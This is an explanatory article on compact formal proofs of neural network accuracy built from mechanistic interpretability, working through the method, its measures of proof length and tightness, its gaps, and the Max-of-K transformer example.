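# Compact proofs of neural network performance from mechanistic interpretability

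## Background: reverse-engineered networks and formal proof

A compact proof of neural network performance is a formal argument that a particular trained network answers correctly on at least a certain share of its possible inputs, together with a computation that anyone can rerun to check the figure. The proof is compact if this check takes much less computation than running the network on every input. To achieve this, researchers first reconstruct the algorithm that the trained weights carry out, then use it to deal with large groups of inputs at once. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method on very small networks that output the largest number in a short list.

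Ordinary testing takes a sample of inputs and counts the errors. For average performance this is cheap and works well, since standard statistics limits how far a random sample is likely to mislead. It works badly for rare failures. A network that goes wrong on one input in a million will pass a test on 10,000 random inputs about 99 times in 100. A proof covers every input in a stated set, including the ones nobody thought of trying. (It doesn't follow that every proof rules out rare disasters: a proof that accuracy is at least 95% leaves open what happens on the other 5%.)

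The obvious way to cover every input is to run the network on all of them. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Jason Gross, who led the 2024 work, told his interviewer Filan in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* that checking them takes a minute to a minute and a half. Each additional number multiplies the work by 64. Gross compared the computation needed for twenty numbers to that of training GPT-4, but this is a large underestimate if the vocabulary stays at 64, because sixteen more numbers multiply that minute by $64^{16}$, or nearly $10^{29}$. A language model may have a vocabulary of 50,000 and takes much longer inputs, so checking them all is infeasible.

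### The parts of a small transformer

The first compact proofs concerned transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes a sequence of $k$ tokens, each from a fixed vocabulary of $v$ tokens. In a language model the tokens are words or pieces of words; in the largest-number task each integer is a token. The network looks up a vector of $d$ numbers for each token in a learned table called the embedding. It then adds a second learned vector that encodes the token's position. At the output, another learned matrix $U$ converts a vector of width $d$ into $v$ scores called logits, one per vocabulary token. The token with the highest logit is the network's answer.

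In between, attention heads move information from one position to another. Write $h_i$ for the vector at position $i$. A head has four learned matrices, $Q$, $K$, $V$ and $O$ (query, key, value and output), and in the simplest case, with one head as wide as the model, it first computes a score for every pair of positions and then turns the scores into weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{(h_i Q)(h_j K)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\alpha_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{\alpha_{im}}}$$

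The second formula is the softmax. It makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1, and because of the exponential a modest lead in score becomes a large lead in weight: a score that is higher by 3 gets about twenty times the weight. When $a_{ij}$ is large, position $i$ "attends to" position $j$. The head then adds a weighted mixture of what it finds at the earlier positions and at position $i$ itself:

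$$h_i' = h_i + \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, h_j V O$$

The lone $h_i$ on the right is the residual connection. Each part of a transformer adds its output to the running vector instead of replacing it, so the final vector is a sum of contributions that one can study separately.

Most transformers also contain ReLU layers or something similar. Such a layer multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix, adds a constant vector, sets every negative entry to zero (the ReLU, $\max(0, x)$), and multiplies by a second matrix. The ReLU makes proofs much harder. Two matrix multiplications in a row are equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix, which one can compute once and inspect. With a ReLU between them, no single matrix works for every input, because which entries become zero depends on the input. Softmax causes a similar problem.

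One more piece of linear algebra is necessary. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it. A multiplication table has rank one: the entry in row $i$, column $j$ is just $i \times j$, so one list of numbers for the rows and one for the columns determine the whole table. A $64 \times 64$ matrix has 4,096 entries, but if it has rank one, 128 numbers describe it. Real weight matrices rarely have rank exactly one, though some come close, and the singular value decomposition (SVD) measures how close. It writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces,

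$$M = \sigma_1 u_1 w_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 w_2^\top + \cdots$$

with vectors $u_i$ and $w_i$ of length 1 and singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \cdots \ge 0$. If $\sigma_1$ dwarfs the rest, the first piece is nearly the whole matrix. The SVD also limits the error from keeping only that piece, since the remainder can stretch a vector by a factor of at most $\sigma_2$.

### How researchers test a mechanistic explanation

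Mechanistic interpretability studies a network's weights and internal activations to work out how it computes its outputs. The goal is a mechanistic explanation, an account of the algorithm that the trained weights carry out. Researchers often break this account into circuits, which are parts of the network, or paths through it, that each carry out one identifiable step.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), repeatedly uses induction as a case study. After the sequence A B C A B, a language model should predict C. In a two-layer transformer without ReLU layers, one head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C contains information about the B before it. At the final B, a second head attends strongly to positions that received information about a B. It therefore attends to C and raises C's logit.

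Researchers usually check such an explanation by ablation. They overwrite the output of one part of the network and measure performance, which should drop if the explanation gives that part a role and otherwise stay the same. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the part's average output over a dataset, and resampling ablation with its output on another, randomly chosen input. For instance, Nanda and Lieberum claimed that a small network performs modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) using a few key frequencies. Zeroing those frequencies wrecked its performance, while zeroing random other frequencies had no effect.

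*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues for resampling, which replaces a part's output with its output on another input, over replacing it with zero or an average. Zeros and averages push the network into states that it never enters in normal use, with unpredictable effects on measured performance. They also test the wrong claim. When researchers say "this part doesn't matter here," they usually mean that its output carries no relevant information about the current input, which is what resampling tests.

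Causal scrubbing extends the idea to a whole explanation. Suppose a network takes three numbers, and the explanation is that part A computes whether the first exceeds 3, part B whether the second does, part D whether either does, and part C nothing relevant. The first number exceeds 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4). If the explanation is right, A's output on one input should work equally well on the other, so the test substitutes one for the other. C's output can come from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the network's output, making as many permitted swaps as it can and drawing each replacement at random from the dataset. It then compares the resulting loss (the measure of error that training minimises) with the original network's loss.

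The explanations recovered only part of the networks' performance, on a scale where 100% is the original network's loss and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels. For a network that classified strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced, the full explanation recovered 72%. A first hypothesis about induction, close to the account above, recovered 35%, and allowing information to flow along additional pathways raised this to 86%. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later described these as negative results about interpretability and wrote that they led the group to abandon the field a few months afterwards. He thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy size, where faithfulness means how closely an explanation matches what the network computes.

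But even a perfect score would prove nothing about inputs outside the dataset. Causal scrubbing can only swap in activations from inputs in the dataset, so if no second input shares the relevant property, that part of the explanation goes untested. If two features nearly always occur together in the data, an explanation that mistakes one for the other will pass. Redwood Research also describes a failure that arises when a network uses a rule of thumb along with other circuits that suppress it where it doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule does apply, the suppressing circuits only hurt performance, so an explanation that omits them can look complete or overstate how much of the performance it accounts for.

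*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that a circuit can match the full network at a finite set of points but stop matching it after small changes to the input. It therefore requires a proof of agreement throughout a region around each point. Gross and colleagues also want a guarantee, but over all the inputs in the stated set. To get it, they replace whatever an explanation leaves out with the most harmful values possible instead of random ones (pessimal ablation).

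### Robustness verification and PAC-Bayes bounds

Proofs about neural networks existed well before this work. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) defines the general verification problem as deciding, for a given network, whether every input that satisfies one condition leads to an output that satisfies another. In practice, the property to be verified is mostly local robustness, which means that the network assigns the same class to a given image and to every image that differs from it only slightly.

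Gross summed up the older techniques as interval propagation and case analysis. Interval propagation lets the input vary a little and computes, layer by layer, a lower and an upper limit for each internal number. If the limits are too loose to settle the question, the verifier splits the problem into cases and tries again on each. *FocusBranch* (2026) is a recent example of this branch-and-bound approach. It starts from one nominal input and a perturbation budget, marks a case as safe when its computed bound is positive, and keeps splitting the undecided cases until none remain or it finds a counterexample. The number of cases can grow very quickly. According to *Additive Models Explained* (2025), the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Progress has still been steady enough to support a regular competition. The seventh compared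 tools for speed and scalability on standard hardware, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

The computation required, rather than the definition, limits verification to the neighbourhood of one image. Gross and colleagues attribute part of that computation to the way people find these proofs, because most start from the network's architecture and ignore what the particular weights have learned. A compact proof starts from the learned algorithm. It concerns global performance, meaning average accuracy over an entire input distribution, whereas a robustness certificate for one image does not apply to the next.

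PAC-Bayes bounds do concern global performance. They limit the error that a model will make on new data, given its error on the training data. One fixes a probability distribution $P$ over models before seeing any data, and after training one chooses another, $Q$, that concentrates on models like the trained one. In the form that appears in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), the guarantee holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the random draw of $n$ training examples. It limits how far the average true error of models from $Q$ can exceed their average training error. Leaving aside a term in $\delta$, the limit is about

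$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)}{2n}}$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far $Q$ has moved from $P$.

Gross and colleagues describe such results as statistical guarantees about a training procedure, which oversimplifies a little. The framework places no constraint on how one picks the model, as *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes; the bound depends on the model's likelihood under the prior and its measured performance. A weaker contrast with compact proofs still holds. A PAC-Bayes guarantee can fail if the training sample was unlucky, and for large networks it often applies to something other than the network people use. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025), several of the best-known bounds hold for compressed or quantized models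 (ones with their weights rounded to fewer digits) and may not hold for the originals. A compact proof has no failure probability and applies to one set of weights without modification. However, it needs an exact statement of the inputs, such as "all lists of four integers from 0 to 63, each equally likely", whereas a PAC-Bayes bound needs only random examples.

### Who began the work, and why its aim changed

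The 2024 paper has eight authors. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment, funded the work, and Paul Christiano, the center's founder, gave the project its initial support. Gross's background is in software verification. During his doctorate he was on a team that verified the encryption code used in HTTPS, and he helps develop Coq, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. Rajashree Agrawal contributed to the earliest experiment and to the idea of pessimal ablation. Lawrence Chan, who had also worked on causal scrubbing, led the writing.

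Filan suggested to Gross that the project could aim either to use interpretability to obtain guarantees about networks or to judge interpretability by the proofs it makes possible. Gross answered that it began with guarantees and "sort of morphed" into judging explanations, mainly because proofs about networks are very hard to get. Nobody is close to one for a model like GPT-4, but the attempt already yields advice for interpretability researchers. For example, it shows which parts of a network are hardest to compress (so far, the nonlinear ones) and are therefore least understood.

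His second reason concerns the future of automated interpretability. OpenAI had used one language model to label the neurons of another, and Gross found it hard to say how much to trust the labels. A proof is easier to grade. He thinks a short proof with a tight bound shows deep understanding, and that a system under strong pressure to score well can't produce one by cheating. The bounds also don't need to be as tight for this purpose. A bound of 60% on a network that is right 99.9% of the time is of little value as a guarantee, but it can still show that one explanation is better than another that gives a bound of 30% with a proof of the same length.

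## What is proved and how the length of a proof is measured

Every compact proof establishes a statement of the same form. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the trained network, $\mathbf{t}$ an input, $l$ the correct label for that input, and $\mathcal{D}$ a probability distribution over pairs of labels and inputs. A scoring function $f$ grades the network's answer. Gross and colleagues prove that the expected score $\bar{s}$, averaged over pairs drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, is at least some number $b$:

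$$\bar{s} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(l, \mathcal{M}(\mathbf{t}))\big] \ge b$$

In their work, $f$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\mathcal{D}$ gives every list of numbers the same probability, so $\bar{s}$ is the true accuracy and $b$ is the accuracy bound. The template also allows other scores and distributions as long as they have exact definitions, so proving a theorem of this form about helpfulness would require a formula for helpfulness.

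### A program and an argument about it

The proof has two parts. $C$ is a program that reads a network's weights and returns a number. $Q$ is a mathematical argument that this number is never too high, whatever the weights (it has nothing to do with the query matrix, which happens to share the letter):

$$\text{for every } \mathcal{M}': \quad C(\mathcal{M}') \le \bar{s}(\mathcal{M}')$$

Here $\bar{s}(\mathcal{M}')$ is the expected score of the network $\mathcal{M}'$. Running $C$ on the actual network gives $b$. The complete proof is $Q$ together with a trace, or step-by-step record, of that run.

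The mechanistic explanation guides the design of $C$, but $Q$ doesn't assume that the explanation is correct. $C$ takes shortcuts that produce a high number only if the network works roughly as the explanation says. On a badly trained network, or one that uses a different algorithm, $C$ returns a low number and the theorem is still true. Researchers can therefore write $Q$ once and reuse it. Gross and colleagues applied the same arguments to 151 networks trained from different random seeds.

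In the simplest case, the brute-force proof, $C$ runs the network on every input and returns the fraction of right answers. $Q$ takes one line, because that fraction is the accuracy by definition. All the length is in the trace, and nearly all of it still is when $Q$ is harder. The networks have 8,320 parameters, and even the fastest useful versions of $C$ perform about two million operations on them, so a few more pages of mathematics add little to the length.

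### An example with 100 inputs

Suppose a network can receive 100 inputs, all equally likely. Its logits are the sum of a part that the explanation covers and a leftover part. $C$ sorts the inputs into four groups of 25. For each group, $C$ computes the smallest lead that the correct answer's logit could have over all the others, by taking the lowest lead that the explained part produces in the group and subtracting 1.2, the most that the leftover part could reduce the lead.

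| Group | Lowest lead from explained part | Lead after subtracting 1.2 | Inputs certified correct | Inputs the network gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0 | 23 |

In groups 1 to 3 the lead stays positive even in the worst case, so the network must get all 75 inputs right. In group 4 the lead might fall to −0.4, so $C$ counts all 25 as errors. The bound is therefore $b = 75/100 = 0.75$, while the true accuracy is 0.98. The proof does not use the last column, which requires running the network 100 times to fill in.

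One can also prove a bound of 0.75 without understanding the network, by running it on 75 inputs that it gets right and counting the other 25 as errors. Gross described this to Filan as the baseline that an explanation has to beat. Each additional correct run adds 0.01 to the bound until it reaches the true accuracy. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, a bound of 50% would take about 8.4 million runs.

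In slides on the 2024 work, Gross and colleagues plot this line on a graph of bound against computation. It runs from the trivial proof, which gives only the vacuous bound that accuracy is at least 0%, to the brute-force proof. An explanation helps if it leads to a proof above the line. In the example, the four group checks together must take less computation than 75 runs of the network. They might not, since a check that covers 25 inputs at once can easily take more computation than a single run.

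### Pessimal ablation and relaxation

Subtracting 1.2 from every lead is a pessimal ablation of the leftover part. Under resampling ablation, the leftover part might usually shift the lead by only about 0.1. Group 4 would then pass nearly every time and the explanation would look excellent, but a proof can't rely on what usually happens. The subtraction combines the lowest explained lead with the most harmful leftover even if the two never occur on the same input, so the bound is valid but looser.

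*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, an essay from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the difficulty with an image-recognition network in which an early curve-detecting neuron passes its signal to a later one. To guarantee anything about the later neuron, one must rule out an "anti-curve detector" elsewhere in the network that cancels the signal. Interpretability researchers normally assume there isn't one unless somebody points it out. That is reasonable for research, but a proof has to show that no such detector exists or allow for the worst case.

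There is also a practical problem, which is that finding the worst case in a group can be as expensive as checking every input in it. A relaxation replaces the group with a simpler set of cases whose worst case is at least as bad. For example, an attention head outputs a weighted average of some values $v_1, \dots, v_k$, with weights $w_i$ that are positive and sum to 1. There are infinitely many possible weightings, but

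$$\sum_i w_i v_i - \min_j v_j = \sum_i w_i \left(v_i - \min_j v_j\right) \ge 0$$

so the average never falls below the smallest value. Checking $k$ numbers therefore covers every weighting.

This relaxation is useless for the largest-number task. It allows the head to put all its attention on a wrong token, and a network that doesn't attend to the largest number will get the answer wrong, so the bound is 0%. The real network can't distribute its attention so freely, because its attention scores determine the weights. Gross and colleagues therefore look for a set that contains every weighting the network can produce, excludes enough others to give a useful bound, and has extremes that take little computation to find.

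More formally, a relaxation of a group $X_i$ is a set of "relaxed inputs" with its own scoring function $h_i$. The relaxed inputs need not be anything that the network could really receive. But every real input must have a relaxed counterpart that scores no better than it does:

$$f(l, \mathcal{M}(\mathbf{t})) \ge h_i(\mathbf{t}^{\text{relaxed}})$$

$Q$ then proves that if $h_i$ is at least $b_i$ on a small set of boundary cases, it is at least $b_i$ on every relaxed input, and hence the network scores at least $b_i$ on the whole group. When the researchers write $Q$, they work out by hand where the extremes can lie, so $C$ only has to evaluate the boundary cases using the network's weights. Most optimisation software instead searches for extremes while it runs.

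### Length and tightness

Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof in two ways. The first is how fast the running time of $C$ grows with the size of the model and its input. For brute force, the running time is proportional to $v^{k+1}kd$, so with four numbers in the list, doubling the vocabulary multiplies the running time by 32. The second is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) that $C$ performs, averaged over a set of trained networks. The growth rate is more informative about larger models, but it omits constant factors, which the FLOP count includes. The researchers estimated this count by running their code on "phantom" arrays, which have a shape but no contents, and adding up the approximate number of FLOPs in each operation. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), part of an effort to build proofs from automatically learned features, still measures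 compactness by the FLOPs needed to verify a bound.

Tightness is $b/\bar{s}$, the accuracy bound divided by the true accuracy. In the example it is $0.75/0.98$, or about 0.77. Dividing by $\bar{s}$ avoids penalising a proof for the network's own mistakes. However, $\bar{s}$ isn't always available. For lists of four numbers brute force gives it exactly, but for longer lists Gross and colleagues had to estimate it by sampling, so the tightness they report there combines a proven number with a statistical one. (They also calculate the "unexplained dimensionality" of a proof, which concerns how much the explanation leaves open and not what the proof costs.)

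Proof length differs from the size of the explanation. Gross told Filan that he wants to compress the record of running the network on every input, not the network itself. A description with many more parameters than the network can still shorten this record if only a few of those parameters matter for any one input.

### Why checking time counts and finding time doesn't

Proof length measures the work of checking a proof and leaves out the work of finding it. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes a while, for example, but confirming that 83 and 97 are factors takes one multiplication. For the singular value decomposition, the FLOP count includes verifying that the vectors are orthonormal and that the pieces multiply out to the original matrix, but not finding the decomposition. It also leaves out the time people spend studying the network and, for the baseline, the search for 75 inputs that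 the network gets right.

This makes sense for judging explanations, since an explanation is no worse for being hard to discover, but it is less satisfactory for obtaining guarantees. Gross's plan for building proofs from learned features involves running the network on the whole dataset to construct the proof, which he said would take an extremely large amount of computation (he thought sampling might reduce it). Anyone who does this could record the network's accuracy along the way, so only people who check the result later save any computation. It helps a bit that $Q$ and the design of $C$ can be reused for other networks with the same architecture and task.

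Gross found his own proofs by choosing the length first. He might decide, for instance, that it should grow no faster than the cube of the vocabulary size. $C$ can then check a separate case for each combination of three tokens, but not for each combination of four. Within this limit, he went through the network part by part, trying to capture as much of each part's variation as he could. He could split the inputs differently for each part.

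### What the guarantee covers

Since $C$ handles each group separately, one run gives bounds for many distributions. If group $i$ has probability $p_i$ and the score on it is at least $b_i$, then

$$b = \sum_i p_i b_i$$

In the example, $b_i$ is 1 for groups 1 to 3 and 0 for group 4. If group 4 makes up 40% of the inputs the network receives in use, the bound falls from 0.75 to 0.6. If group 4 never occurs, the bound is 1. The bound doesn't depend on how probability is spread among the inputs within a group, because the worst case covers all of them.

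The groups in the largest-number proofs include every valid list, so Gross and colleagues can bound accuracy under any distribution over valid lists, even one that an adversary picks. That bound may be of little use, and it would fall to zero if the adversary drew only from group 4. If the new distribution is far from uniform, $C$ may also have used most of its computation on inputs that rarely occur. The proofs don't cover inputs outside the stated set, such as a list of five numbers for a network that takes four.

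Filan objected that people who worry about rare disasters don't care much about average accuracy. Gross answered that the same proof strategy works if one gives the important cases more weight or bounds the number of failures instead. The example already shows that at most 25 inputs can fail. To show that none do, $C$ would have to certify all four groups, and Gross acknowledged that such bounds might be much worse. He expects this flexibility to carry over to other tasks, because nearly every proof about a network begins by splitting the inputs into cases.

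I think the reply is right as far as it goes, but it depends on someone knowing which cases are important.

The proof still shows which inputs are in doubt. Running the network on the 25 inputs in group 4 would resolve that doubt with a quarter of the computation brute force needs, but in a large network the uncertified groups would be far too big to check this way.

Accuracy also ignores how confident the network is, unlike log-loss, the usual training loss for such networks. Write $\Delta\ell_i$ for the logit of token $i$ minus the logit of the correct token. The answer is correct if $\Delta\ell_i$ is negative for every wrong token, and the log-loss is

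$$\log \sum_i e^{\Delta\ell_i}$$

$C$ already computes limits on $\Delta\ell_i$, so it can limit the loss as well. With 64 tokens, a lead of at least 3 over every wrong token guarantees a correct answer but limits the loss only to about 1.42, which is poor given that uniform guessing gives 4.16. A lead of 10 limits it to about 0.003. The shorter proofs in the 2024 work skip lists in which the largest number and the runner-up are too close together, and count them as errors. A skipped list adds at most one error, but its log-loss has no maximum, so $C$ would need a separate limit on the loss for those lists.

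The length of a proof also depends on the formal system. Gross and colleagues accept any system in which checking time is proportional to the length of the proof. ZFC set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics, qualifies, and so does the logic behind the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Dependent type theories, such as the logics of Coq and Lean, don't qualify directly, because a short proof can require the checker to carry out a long computation. "Run the network on every input" could then count as a very short proof. Counting the checker's steps instead of the lines of the proof solves this problem.

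### Two gaps in the 2024 proofs

No machine has checked the 2024 proofs from end to end. Gross told Filan that $C$ is a function in PyTorch, a neural network library, and that $Q$ was still on pen and paper, although a proof assistant could handle it. A reader therefore has to trust that $Q$ contains no mistake and that the code implements the algorithm $Q$ describes. The slides list automatic formalisation of the proofs as an open problem.

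The other gap concerns arithmetic. $Q$ is about real numbers, but computers run both $C$ and the network in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every step. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again, so the order of additions can change the result. Splitting a network's output into a sum of separate paths, as these proofs do, is exact only for real numbers. To close the gap, one needs a limit $\varepsilon$ on the rounding error in $C$ and a limit $\varepsilon'$ on the difference between the network's accuracy in the two kinds of arithmetic. The guarantee for the network as it actually runs is then

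$$\text{accuracy} \ge b - \varepsilon - \varepsilon'$$

Gross and colleagues left the correction for rounding errors to future work and expected existing methods to be enough. The correction is probably small, since rounding can change an answer only when two logits are nearly equal. But until someone calculates it, the theorem strictly applies only to an idealised version of the network that computes without rounding.

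Neither gap appears to have been closed since, though later work provides some of what is needed. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) presents theorems, all checked in Lean 4, about what attention layers can compute. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, derived most of the theory in ordinary mathematical language. Straightforward prompting then produced the Lean versions, which human researchers tidied up. These theorems don't bound the performance of any trained network, but they suggest that formalising $Q$ now mostly requires someone to do the work.

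*BlockCert* (2025) comes closer to a statement about particular models. It includes a machine-checked proof, written in Lean 4, that error bounds for the blocks of a transformer combine into a bound for the whole, provided that no block magnifies a change in its input by more than a known factor. However, *BlockCert* applies the theorem to the language model TinyLlama using measured errors for each block rather than proven bounds, so the result isn't a guarantee over all inputs.

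*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) uses an automatic solver to verify a small quote-closing circuit on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set. The solver works in real arithmetic, so the rounding problem remains, and it verifies a calibrated artifact, not the unmodified model. *TorchLean* (2026) formalises neural networks in Lean and cites Flocq, a Coq library for proofs about floating-point algorithms that Gross and colleagues also pointed to. Such tools could provide a basis for calculating $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$ for a trained network.

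## The Max-of-K transformer and a proof that avoids checking every input

The network behind the first compact proofs has one layer, one attention head, no ReLU layer and internal vectors of width $d = 32$. It reads $k = 4$ integers from 0 to 63, so its vocabulary size is $v = 64$, and it should return the largest. Gross and colleagues call this task Max-of-K. They wanted the simplest setting for testing whether formal reasoning about a network can take less computation than brute force. Four integers is the longest list for which they could still run the brute-force proof.

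Each of the 151 networks was trained on 384,000 random lists, less than 2.5% of the possible ones, in under an hour on one processor. Their mean accuracy over all possible lists is 0.9992, so they can't have memorised the answers. On average, a network gets about 13,400 of the 16.8 million lists wrong, but the standard deviation across networks (0.0015) is larger than the mean error rate (0.0008), so a few bad networks must account for much of the average error.

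Only the output at the last position counts as the answer, so the vector of the last number in the list produces the query that decides where the head attends. That number is called the query token, written $t_q$ here, and the largest number in the list is $t_{\max}$. They can be the same number.

### Splitting the network into paths

Write $E[t]$ for the embedding of token $t$ and $P[i]$ for the vector that encodes position $i$. The network starts with $E[t_i] + P[i]$ at each position. If $a_i$ is the attention that the last position pays to position $i$, the logits are

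$$\ell = \sum_i a_i \,\big(E[t_i] + P[i]\big)\, VOU \;+\; \big(E[t_q] + P[k]\big)\, U$$

The first term is the OV circuit, which determines what attended tokens contribute to the output. The second is the direct path, which runs along the residual connection and bypasses attention. The QK circuit computes the weights $a_i$.

Since each vector is a token part plus a position part, one can multiply out the brackets and separate the two. Gross and colleagues first move the average position vector $\bar{P}$ into the token part, which leaves the position part as small as possible. So $\bar{E}[t] = E[t] + \bar{P}$ and $\hat{P}[i] = P[i] - \bar{P}$. For the query token they use $E_q[t] = E[t] + P[k]$, because it always sits in the last position. Five matrices then describe the whole network:

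| Matrix | Product | Size | What an entry gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQKE | $E_q Q K^\top \bar{E}^\top$ | 64 × 64 | attention score from a query token to a token |
| EQKP | $E_q Q K^\top \hat{P}^\top$ | 64 × 4 | attention score from a query token to a position |
| EVOU | $\bar{E} V O U$ | 64 × 64 | effect on each logit of attending to a token |
| PVOU | $\hat{P} V O U$ | 4 × 64 | effect on each logit of attending to a position |
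| EU | $E_q U$ | 64 × 64 | effect of the query token on each logit through the direct path |

The attention score of position $i$ is $(\text{EQKE}[t_q, t_i] + \text{EQKP}[t_q, i])/\sqrt{d}$, softmax turns the scores into weights, and the logit of any answer $w$ is

$$\ell_w = \sum_i a_i \big(\text{EVOU}[t_i, w] + \text{PVOU}[i, w]\big) + \text{EU}[t_q, w]$$

This is exact apart from rounding, and it holds for any network with this architecture, whatever it has learned. The five matrices have 12,800 entries in total, more than the 8,320 parameters they come from, but they are easier to reason about because softmax is now the only nonlinear step between them and the answer.

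### What the trained networks do

Gross and colleagues examined one network by hand and then calculated the same statistics for all 151. Their explanation is that the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output.

The evidence for the attention half comes from the singular value decomposition of EQKE. Its first singular value is about 7,800 on average and its second about 13, so the matrix is very nearly rank one. The query-side vector of the leading piece is almost constant, with entries of about 0.124 (a perfectly constant vector of length 1 with 64 entries would have 0.125 everywhere). The key-side vector $r$ rises steadily with the size of the token. Hence

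$$\text{EQKE}[t_q, t] \approx 7800 \cdot \tfrac{1}{8} \cdot r_t$$

and the query token drops out. Whatever the last number is, the head prefers larger tokens, and to about the same degree. After division by $\sqrt{d}$, the score rises by 1.236 on average when the token increases by 1. Exponentiated, that gives each number about 3.4 times the attention of the number just below it. Position makes little difference. The scaled entries of EQKP average about 0.3, and when the researchers set EQKP to zero, mean accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

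For copying, the important entries of EVOU are on its diagonal, which shows how much attending to a token raises that token's own logit. Off-diagonal entries average about 22 logits below the corresponding diagonal entry. For most tokens the diagonal entry is also the largest in its row, but not for the smallest numbers, up to about 6. A list's largest number is in that range only if all four numbers are, which is true of $7^4 = 2{,}401$ lists, or about 0.014%. Only about 55 such lists would appear in 384,000 random training examples, so getting them wrong added little to the training loss. These lists also can't account for most of the 13,400 errors that an average network makes.

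The remaining two matrices matter much less. PVOU is negligible. The entries of EU are about 2.5 in size and mostly add a small bias towards larger numbers, regardless of the query token. This makes sense because larger numbers are more often the maximum. EU also has a faint diagonal, which slightly favours the query token as the answer.

### The brute-force proof

The brute-force proof uses none of this and instead checks all $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ lists one at a time. Gross and colleagues estimate that it takes about $2^{47}$ FLOPs.

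To avoid checking every list, the program has to draw conclusions about many lists from calculations on a few. The five matrices help because most of them depend on only one or two tokens at a time. Softmax makes this difficult because each token's weight depends on all the others.

### Why a few pure sequences can stand for all the rest

The program has to show that $\Delta\ell_w = \ell_w - \ell_{t_{\max}}$ is negative for every wrong answer $w$. This difference is the sum of a direct part, a position part and a token part, so adding upper bounds on the three parts gives an upper bound on the total.

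The program can read the direct part, $\text{EU}[t_q, w] - \text{EU}[t_q, t_{\max}]$, straight from the table. It bounds the position part with the simple relaxation that puts all the attention on the worst position. That relaxation is useless for tokens, but it loosens the bound for positions only slightly because the entries of PVOU are so small.

That leaves the token part. Fix the query token, the largest number and a wrong answer $w$, and let

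$$g_t = \text{EVOU}[t, w] - \text{EVOU}[t, t_{\max}]$$

be the advantage that attending to $t$ gives the wrong answer. Also write $u_t$ for the scaled attention score of token $t$, and $p_i$ for the exponential of the scaled score of position $i$. The token part is then

$$s = \frac{\sum_i p_i\, e^{u_{t_i}}\, g_{t_i}}{\sum_i p_i\, e^{u_{t_i}}}$$

A high $s$ is bad for the network. The task is to find the highest value that $s$ can take without trying every list.

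Gross and colleagues do this with pure sequences. A pure sequence contains at most three different tokens: the largest token $t_{\max}$, the query token, and optionally one other token $t'$ that is smaller than the largest. A position in a sequence is free if it is not the last one and does not hold $t_{\max}$. Copying the token from any one free position into all the other free positions makes the sequence pure. They claim that $s$ for the original sequence never exceeds the highest $s$ among the pure sequences made this way.

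The paper proves this by changing two positions at a time and comparing signs, but there is a quicker way to see it. Let the positions that aren't free contribute $N_0$ to the numerator and $D_0$ to the denominator, and let $f$ be the sum of $p_i$ over the free positions. A pure sequence with $t'$ in every free position has

$$s(t') = \frac{N_0 + f\, e^{u_{t'}} g_{t'}}{D_0 + f\, e^{u_{t'}}}$$

The numerator for the original list is

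$$N_0 + \sum_{\text{free } i} p_i\, e^{u_{t_i}} g_{t_i} = \sum_{\text{free } i} \frac{p_i}{f}\Big(N_0 + f\, e^{u_{t_i}} g_{t_i}\Big)$$

because the fractions $p_i/f$ sum to 1. So it is a weighted average of the pure numerators. The denominator is an average of the pure denominators with the same weights. All the denominators are positive, so the ratio must lie between the lowest and the highest pure ratio. This is the property that Gross and colleagues call the convexity of softmax. Nothing in the argument depends on the task being to find a maximum, which fits their remark that the theorems apply to other tasks in which a network retrieves one element from a list.

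### One list worked through

In the list (30, 42, 50, 10), the largest number is 50, the query token is 10, and the first two positions are free. Filling them with 30 gives (30, 30, 50, 10), and filling them with 42 gives (42, 42, 50, 10). If both pass the check, the network outputs 50 on the original list.

The program does not want to repeat this for every arrangement of the same numbers, so it considers the worst order. The query token has to stay at the end, but the 50 could be in any of the first three positions. There are six pure sequences to consider:

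- with 30: (30, 30, 50, 10), (30, 50, 30, 10) and (50, 30, 30, 10);
- with 42: (42, 42, 50, 10), (42, 50, 42, 10) and (50, 42, 42, 10).

(The main text of the paper defines the set more broadly, to include pure sequences with other numbers of copies. For this list the broader set has 31 members, but the algorithm in the appendix doesn't need them all.)

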